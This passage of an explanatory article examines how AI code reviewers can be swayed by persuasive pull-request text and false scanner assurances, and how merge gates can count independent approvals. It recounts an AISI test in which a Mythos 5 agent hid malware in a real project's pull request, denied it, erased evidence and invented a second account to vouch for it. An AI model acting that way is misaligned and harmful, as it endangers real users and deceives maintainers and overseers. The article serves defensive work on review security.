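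Repeated attempts alone don't explain these successes. If a reviewer independently approved a bad change 20% of the time, an attacker with 11 attempts would succeed in about 91% of cases (1 − 0.8¹¹) without improving the argument. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked this by resubmitting plain pull requests and by generating new descriptions from scratch, with the same number of reviews. Both succeeded far less often than revising the argument. In repeat reviews of the successful pull requests, Claude Code approved 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

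The attacker can keep trying in a private copy of the project, for less than two dollars per attempt on average, and submit only the version that passed, so the maintainers never see the rejected ones.

### Does removing the metadata restore the reviewer's judgement?

Alexopoulos and colleagues then removed the persuasive description from each of the 32 successful pull requests and had the tools review them again. Claude Code rejected 12 of 17, but CodeRabbit rejected only 4 of 15. When the researchers also removed the commit messages and the added code comments from the remaining 16, the tools rejected 12 more, for a total of 28 of 32.

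With the persuasive text removed, four changes still passed, the same number as at the start, when the changes had only a bare description. Removing the text therefore undid the effect of the persuasion but did not make the tools better at finding flaws. The removal has to cover more than the description, since an attacker can put the same argument in a code comment.

This is a stronger defence than a warning because text the model doesn't receive can't sway it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarizes related work in which false claims of safety in code comments helped vulnerable code evade AI reviewers. In that work too, separating the code from comments the reviewer couldn't verify worked better than telling the reviewer to distrust them.

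Owen's team would also have to consider what the reviewer can look up. An agent that can run Git commands can find the author and message of each commit in the project's history, even if its prompt contains no names. A small program could prepare a copy for review in which the proposed commits have a neutral author and message. It should leave the older history unchanged, because the reviewer can use it to see that a change undoes an earlier security fix.

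The reviewer loses very little when the author is hidden, since Owen's name doesn't help anyone find a flaw. Hiding the description is worse, because the reviewer can no longer compare the code with what it is supposed to do. In several of the tests with stock phrases, Claude Code detected that the description contradicted the code. It had accepted one change with a bare description, but rejected it when it was described as adding a protection that the code was removing.

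The team could have the model review each change twice, once with only the code and once with all the accompanying information. The second review could add objections but not withdraw any from the first. A persuasive description then couldn't remove a concern, but the model could still notice when the description contradicts the code. Reviewing twice would cost more and produce more false alarms, and the team should try it on old vulnerabilities before relying on it.

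### Trusting a tool's assurances

Results from a security scanner are harder to deal with, because the team wants the reviewer to use them. Liu and Gao tested what happens when some of those results are false. Their program examined C and C++ functions and wrote notes about their safety checks, such as whether the code checks that a value is in range before using it. They then gave models either true notes, false assurances that a missing check was present, or false warnings that an existing check was missing. The study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 reviews.

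True notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. False assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never reduced accuracy significantly and sometimes improved it. After reading that a check was missing, a model tended to look for it and could then find it in the code, whereas models questioned false assurances far less often.

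This fits poorly with the volume-knob explanation. If context only made a model more or less willing to flag code, false assurances and false alarms should change its verdicts by similar amounts. Liu and Gao found that the sizes of the two effects differed in four configurations, then wrote down their prediction and confirmed it on seven other models. They recorded the prediction only internally, so outsiders can't verify that it came before the results. Part of the difference may also come from models that already flag almost everything, because a false alarm can't make them flag much more.

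The two studies gave the models different kinds of information. A note about a specific check gives a model something to look for in the code. A general cue such as "a junior developer wrote this" can't be compared with the code, but it may change how cautious the model is overall.

Warnings were unreliable here too. Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to check gained 18 points at first, but the gain didn't reappear on new data. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed, was more effective. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For another model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. Owen's team should therefore check a scanner's "this is safe" at least as carefully as its alarms.

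### Why do the studies disagree?

According to Liu and Gao's summary, Thornton found that misleading code comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples. Shahriar and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that the best models have become resistant to such comments.

With 100 samples, a small effect is easy to miss. If misleading comments hid five flaws and revealed none, a standard test for paired results would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Five hidden flaws could still be useful to an attacker. But an effect as large as the one on LLaMA 3.3 would have been obvious, so Thornton's result is still good evidence that some models resist misleading comments.

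It is also consistent with the results for Claude Code and CodeRabbit, where stock phrases failed but arguments that a model had adapted to the tools' objections succeeded. A test with fixed comments reveals less about how a reviewer handles a patient attacker than about how it handles a careless one.

The reviewers also had different material. Shahriar and colleagues, like Liu and Gao, showed the models single functions, so a model couldn't check whether another part of the program already prevented the problem. Claude Code and CodeRabbit had the whole project and its history, which should have helped them and may explain why they rejected nearly all the plain attempts, but a well-argued description could still mislead them.

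Alexopoulos and colleagues ran most of their 14,910 queries on old models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3), so GPT-4o-mini's drop from 97% to 4% is weak evidence about a reviewer that a team would choose today. The newest model in the study by Shahriar and colleagues is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they first used in February 2026. Newer models may also resist one kind of influence and not another. Opus 4.5 held up well when simply told that the code was safe, but the review tools that used the Claude 4.5 models accepted the detailed arguments.

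Owen's team can test the reviewer it uses. It could put twenty flaws it has already fixed back into a private copy of the code and submit each one under Owen's name, under Lena's and with no name, keeping all other text the same. It would also need to submit the repaired versions to measure false alarms, and repeat each submission several times to separate the effect of the name from the reviewer's ordinary inconsistency. The results would apply only to the model and instructions tested, so the team would need to repeat the test when either changes.

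## What must be checked before an AI reviewer's approval can permit a merge?

Suppose the team's AI reviewer does well in that test, the team wants its approval to count at the merge gate, and the reviewer then approves a change to the export code. The reviewer judged only the code, but Owen could easily take its approval to mean that a colleague submitted the change and was allowed to, that the code is sound, and that somebody unconnected with the author has checked it.

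| Question | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Who submitted the change? | Which accounts requested, opened and pushed it | Whether somebody else was using one of those accounts |
| May they change this code? | What those accounts may do now | Whether they should have that access |
| Is the code sound? | Whether it builds and passes the tests | Whether it does what the team wants and hides nothing harmful |
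| Is the reviewer independent of the author? | Whether the company's records name the same person behind both accounts | Whether the records are right, and whether both would make the same mistakes |

The approval itself contains little of the information that must be checked. As Farrag and Saber point out, it records that somebody with the authority to approve did so, but not what they understood. GitHub's audit log contains even less, because it records that somebody submitted a review but not whether they approved the change.

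### An agent that vouched for itself

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that an agent had submitted a harmful change and then invented a person to support it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened during a routine test on a cyber range, a simulated network where an agent tries to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour.

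AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. The two models had similar numbers of runs (43 and 35), but one Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions, so the totals are a poor basis for comparing the models.

That agent searched the internet for anything connected with its challenge. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) explains that the agent found a repository whose name matched a word from the exercise, and a developer whose email domain matched an entry in its test network. Neither was connected to AISI. The agent planned to put malicious code into the developer's software and wait for an automatic update to carry it into the simulated network. Its reasoning was wrong throughout, but the code would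 have compromised real people who downloaded the software.

The agent opened a pull request to myNetwork, a network scanner, with malware hidden alongside a working bug fix. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, spotted the malware and posted a warning. The agent denied it and rewrote the branch to remove the evidence. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong.

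A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), includes a summary of the model's reasoning. The agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own denial so that the two would look unconnected. The agent's first account then thanked the second for the "independent verification".

This nearly worked on Demir, who told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to help him evaluate it, and that both supported his original conclusion. The maintainer agreed with him and closed the pull request "for security reasons".

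On July 28, three days after the activity began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm from the activity, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. In some runs, a wrongly configured prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, although agents also overstepped when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She is right that the setup invited an attack, but AISI had not asked the agent to attack a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn,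 who runs Apollo Research, is more worried because similar behaviour has appeared in several developers' models, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of why the agent had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, but the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

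Anthropic did its own analysis, restarting the run from one chosen point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Because the replays all started from that point, they don't show how often any of these models would attack in ordinary use. But the two investigations give a reason to keep an agent's own explanations out of a merge gate, since this agent would have given a confident and false answer if asked whether its change was safe or its supporter independent.

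### When two approvals are one opinion

The agent's second account only posted comments, and the maintainer still made the decision. A gate that counts approvals only from accounts with write access would have ignored that account. The same trick is more dangerous when the second account has write access, because the gate could then count its approval.

Suppose a team requires two approvals, and each honest reviewer misses a particular harmful change 20% of the time. If two honest reviewers judge it independently, both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If an attacker controls one of the approving accounts, the change passes whenever the other reviewer misses it, which is 20% of the time. If the attacker controls both accounts, it always passes. Whenever the change passes, the gate records two approvals, regardless of how many accounts the attacker controls.

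The gate should therefore count the people behind the approvals:

independent approvals = different people behind the approving accounts, excluding anyone behind the change

For example, a change that Owen requested might have approvals from Hanna, Owen's main account, an old account of his and two agents he runs, but only Hanna's approval would count under this rule.

WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026) applies the same reasoning to other decisions that need two people, such as a payout that a second administrator must approve. WorkOS, which sells login software, recommends rejecting an approval from a device that the author has also used. A shared device is a useful warning sign, but this rule can miss one person using two devices, and it can wrongly reject an approval when different colleagues' agents run on the same server.

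Starting two agents separately doesn't make them independent. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

A company can at least record which employee is behind each account, but the maintainer of a public project usually can't. Demir was as much a stranger to myNetwork as the invented user was, yet it would have been wrong to ignore them both. A maintainer can give a stranger's endorsement no weight but let a stranger's warning delay a merge until somebody has checked it, even though a false warning wastes some time.

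### Does a model go easier on its own code?

Even reviewers with different owners may not judge independently. A model that reviews its own change under another account may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the flaw. If the two reviewers in the example always made the same mistakes, they would together miss the full 20%, not 4%. Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere between those figures, but it isn't clear where. The experiments on biased verdicts varied the text around the code but not the model that wrote it, so they can't show whether a model is more lenient with its own work.

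The AISI case provides a little evidence about whether AI reviewers are lenient toward code written by models from the same developer. Demir used Claude to help confirm that code written by another Anthropic model was malicious, so the shared developer didn't prevent detection. But he already suspected the code, and confirming a suspicion is easier than noticing a problem in a routine review. The agent had also said in its pull request that it had done "a quick self-review" and thought the change was ready to merge. This was deception rather than leniency, but it shows that an author's own review shouldn't count as an approval.

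Owen's team could measure the effect with flaws that people later found in the repair agent's code, and a similar set from code that people wrote. Suppose a reviewer that uses the same model as the repair agent finds 60% of the flaws in the human code and 45% of those in the agent's code. A reviewer from another company finds 58% and 53%. Both do worse on the agent's code, so its flaws may simply be harder to find, which would account for about five points. The other ten points of the first reviewer's drop would suggest that it overlooks its own model's mistakes:

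(60 − 45) − (58 − 53) = 10 percentage points

The team would need a few hundred flaws to distinguish a gap of this size from chance. Until it has them, using a different company's model as the reviewer is a sensible precaution if that model is also good at finding flaws. A weak reviewer could still miss more flaws than a strong one that shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

### What do current products forbid?

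Copilot's cloud agent can't approve or merge a pull request, according to the GitHub documentation that Farrag and Saber collected. A person therefore has to review and merge whatever it writes. The other two tools they studied are Claude Code, which requires a person to retry the merge when the agent is in automatic mode, and Devin, which only gives advice.

Cursor's documentation describes an agent that can approve a pull request if the risk falls below a threshold the customer has set. The agent won't approve the change if one of Cursor's enabled bug or security reviews has found something that needs a person's attention. If a pull request changes the approval rules, Cursor applies the existing rules from the target branch, or requires human review if it can't apply them. Without this precaution, a pull request could loosen the rules for its own approval.

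Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions. Farrag and Saber accept that a customer can delegate an evaluation and remain responsible for it, but they object that the approval looks the same whether a person or a program made the judgement.

GitHub's restriction is clearer, but it applies to the cloud agent. An agent that works on Owen's computer under his login, as Claude Code did for kody-w, appears on GitHub as Owen. GitHub's command-line tool has an autopilot mode in which the user grants full permissions and the agent finishes the task without asking for further approval. If Owen's login can merge, an agent that uses it may be able to merge too. A team that doesn't want agents to make this decision has to withhold the credentials for merging from them.

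### A merge gate in fifteen lines

Ordinary software can run the gate, with the model's verdict as just one of its inputs:

```
merge_gate(pr):
    head = pr.latest_commit_id
    rules = rules on the main branch

    # Identity and permission
    submitters = accounts that requested, opened or pushed pr
    permitted = every submitter may change pr.files now

    # Version and independence
    valid = approvals of pr where
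        approval.commit_id == head
        and approval.account may approve pr.files now
        and owner(approval.account) is known
        and owner(approval.account) not in owners(submitters)

    # Soundness
    if tests on head have not passed: return REFUSE
    if valid includes a person: return merge_only(head)
    if valid includes the AI reviewer and permitted
        and rules call pr.files low-risk: return merge_only(head)
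    return WAIT_FOR_A_PERSON
```

The gate takes account IDs and approvals from the code host's records and ignores any names or claims in the text. The agent in AISI's test also left a fake bot message, addressed to other AI agents, that described its pull request as approved and waiting to be merged. Such a message might mislead a model, but it wouldn't add an approval to the gate's list.

The "owner" of an account is the person who directs its work on the change. For the repair agent, that is the requester, Owen. For the AI reviewer, it is whoever maintains its instructions, say Mei. If Mei requests a change, the AI reviewer's approval doesn't count, because she could have told it what to overlook. The last function, `merge_only(head)`, merges the change only if `head` is still the newest commit.

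Three hypothetical cases show what the gate can stop. In each, the change edits a help message that the export page displays as plain text. The team's rules classify the file containing the message as low-risk.

Suppose Lena, who has no access to the repository, opens a pull request whose commits name Owen as the author, and the AI reviewer approves it. The gate checks the permissions of the accounts that submitted the change, regardless of the name on the commits. Lena's account isn't allowed to change the file, so the gate blocks the automatic merge and requires a person's approval. Hanna can still approve the change by hand, so her screen should show that it came from Lena's account. Otherwise, the forged name could mislead her.

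In the second case, Owen asks the repair agent to correct the message, and the AI reviewer approves commit `7c1f` at 14:00. At 14:20 the agent pushes `9e42`, which adds a link that the reviewer hasn't seen. The approval applies only to `7c1f`, so the version check discards it. The reviewer has to review the new commit, which is far less work for a model than for Hanna.

In the third case, Owen also has a test account with permission to approve changes, and he uses it to approve the change he requested. If the company's records list him as the owner of both accounts, the independence check discards the approval. But the records might list the test account under Jonas, a contractor who left in the spring and gave Owen the password. The gate would then merge the change, because the approval is for the latest commit and appears to come from someone who has the right permission and is unconnected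 with Owen.

The error is in the records, so better code in the gate won't fix it. The company has to tie each account to a current employee and close it when that person leaves. For sensitive files, it can also accept approvals only from a short list of named people, so that a forgotten account elsewhere in the company can't be used to approve changes to them.

A bad change can also pass when all the records are correct. Like the token checks, the gate can't detect that planted text has misled the repair agent, so if the AI reviewer misses it too, the wrong help message is merged. The gate limits the damage by accepting the AI reviewer's approval on its own only for files where a mistake would do little harm.

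### Which changes can merge without a person?

Many teams would like that list of files to be long. If agents open 40 pull requests a day and Hanna spends ten minutes on each, she has almost seven hours of reviewing a day, so she will either fall behind or start to skim. Projects have also used bots in reviews before. Farrag and Saber cite Wessel and colleagues' finding that projects merged more pull requests each month after adopting a code review bot, though this doesn't show that the merges were good.

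Human review is also less thorough than an approval suggests. Farrag and Saber summarize several older studies:

- Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft. Only 14% concerned defects, while 29% concerned improvements to the code.
- Czerwonka and colleagues put possible defects at about 15% of reviewers' comments, and maintainability at 50% or more.
- Sadowski and colleagues described a company where reviewers and authors settled over 80% of changes in at most one round of comments.

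These figures describe only what reviewers wrote, so they don't show what reviewers missed. Few comments about defects could mean that the code had few defects. Each study also covered a single company and looked at people reviewing other people's work, so the studies don't measure what happens when one person has to review the output of several agents. The likely danger is that the reviewer approves a change without understanding it. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review", but their paper contains no data.

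Better evidence that attention matters comes from McIntosh and colleagues, who studied three open-source projects and found more post-release defects in components whose reviews had few participants. Those components may have been worse for other reasons, but the result gives little support to the idea that review is only a formality. Another study that Farrag and Saber cite also gives it little support. Alfadel and colleagues found that 2,904 JavaScript projects accepted 65% of Dependabot's security updates, even though these are routine changes.

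A rough calculation can help a team decide where a person's time is worth spending. Suppose 1% of 1,000 small changes are flawed, the AI reviewer misses 40% of those flaws, and Hanna would catch a quarter of what it misses:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1 extra flaw caught

At six minutes per change, the review takes Hanna 100 hours. That is well worth her time if the flaw would send customers the wrong invoices, but not if it is a misspelled help message. These numbers are invented, but a team could estimate its own by having a person review a random sample of the changes that merged automatically.

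The calculation works for honest mistakes but not for attacks, because an attacker who knows that help messages merge automatically will try to do harm through one. An attacker can also practise against a copy of the AI reviewer until a change passes, which is much harder to do with Hanna. This is the strongest reason for requiring a person's approval whenever a change could do serious damage, even if people on average miss as many flaws as the model does.

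The team should therefore define low risk by what a file can do, not by how small the change is or how safe the model rates it. Text that the program only displays can qualify, but documentation pages that can contain working code shouldn't, since an attacker has already tried to use an agent to hide code in one. New software components, workflow files, login and permission code, and the gate's own rules need a person's approval, because a one-line change to any of them can undo the other checks.
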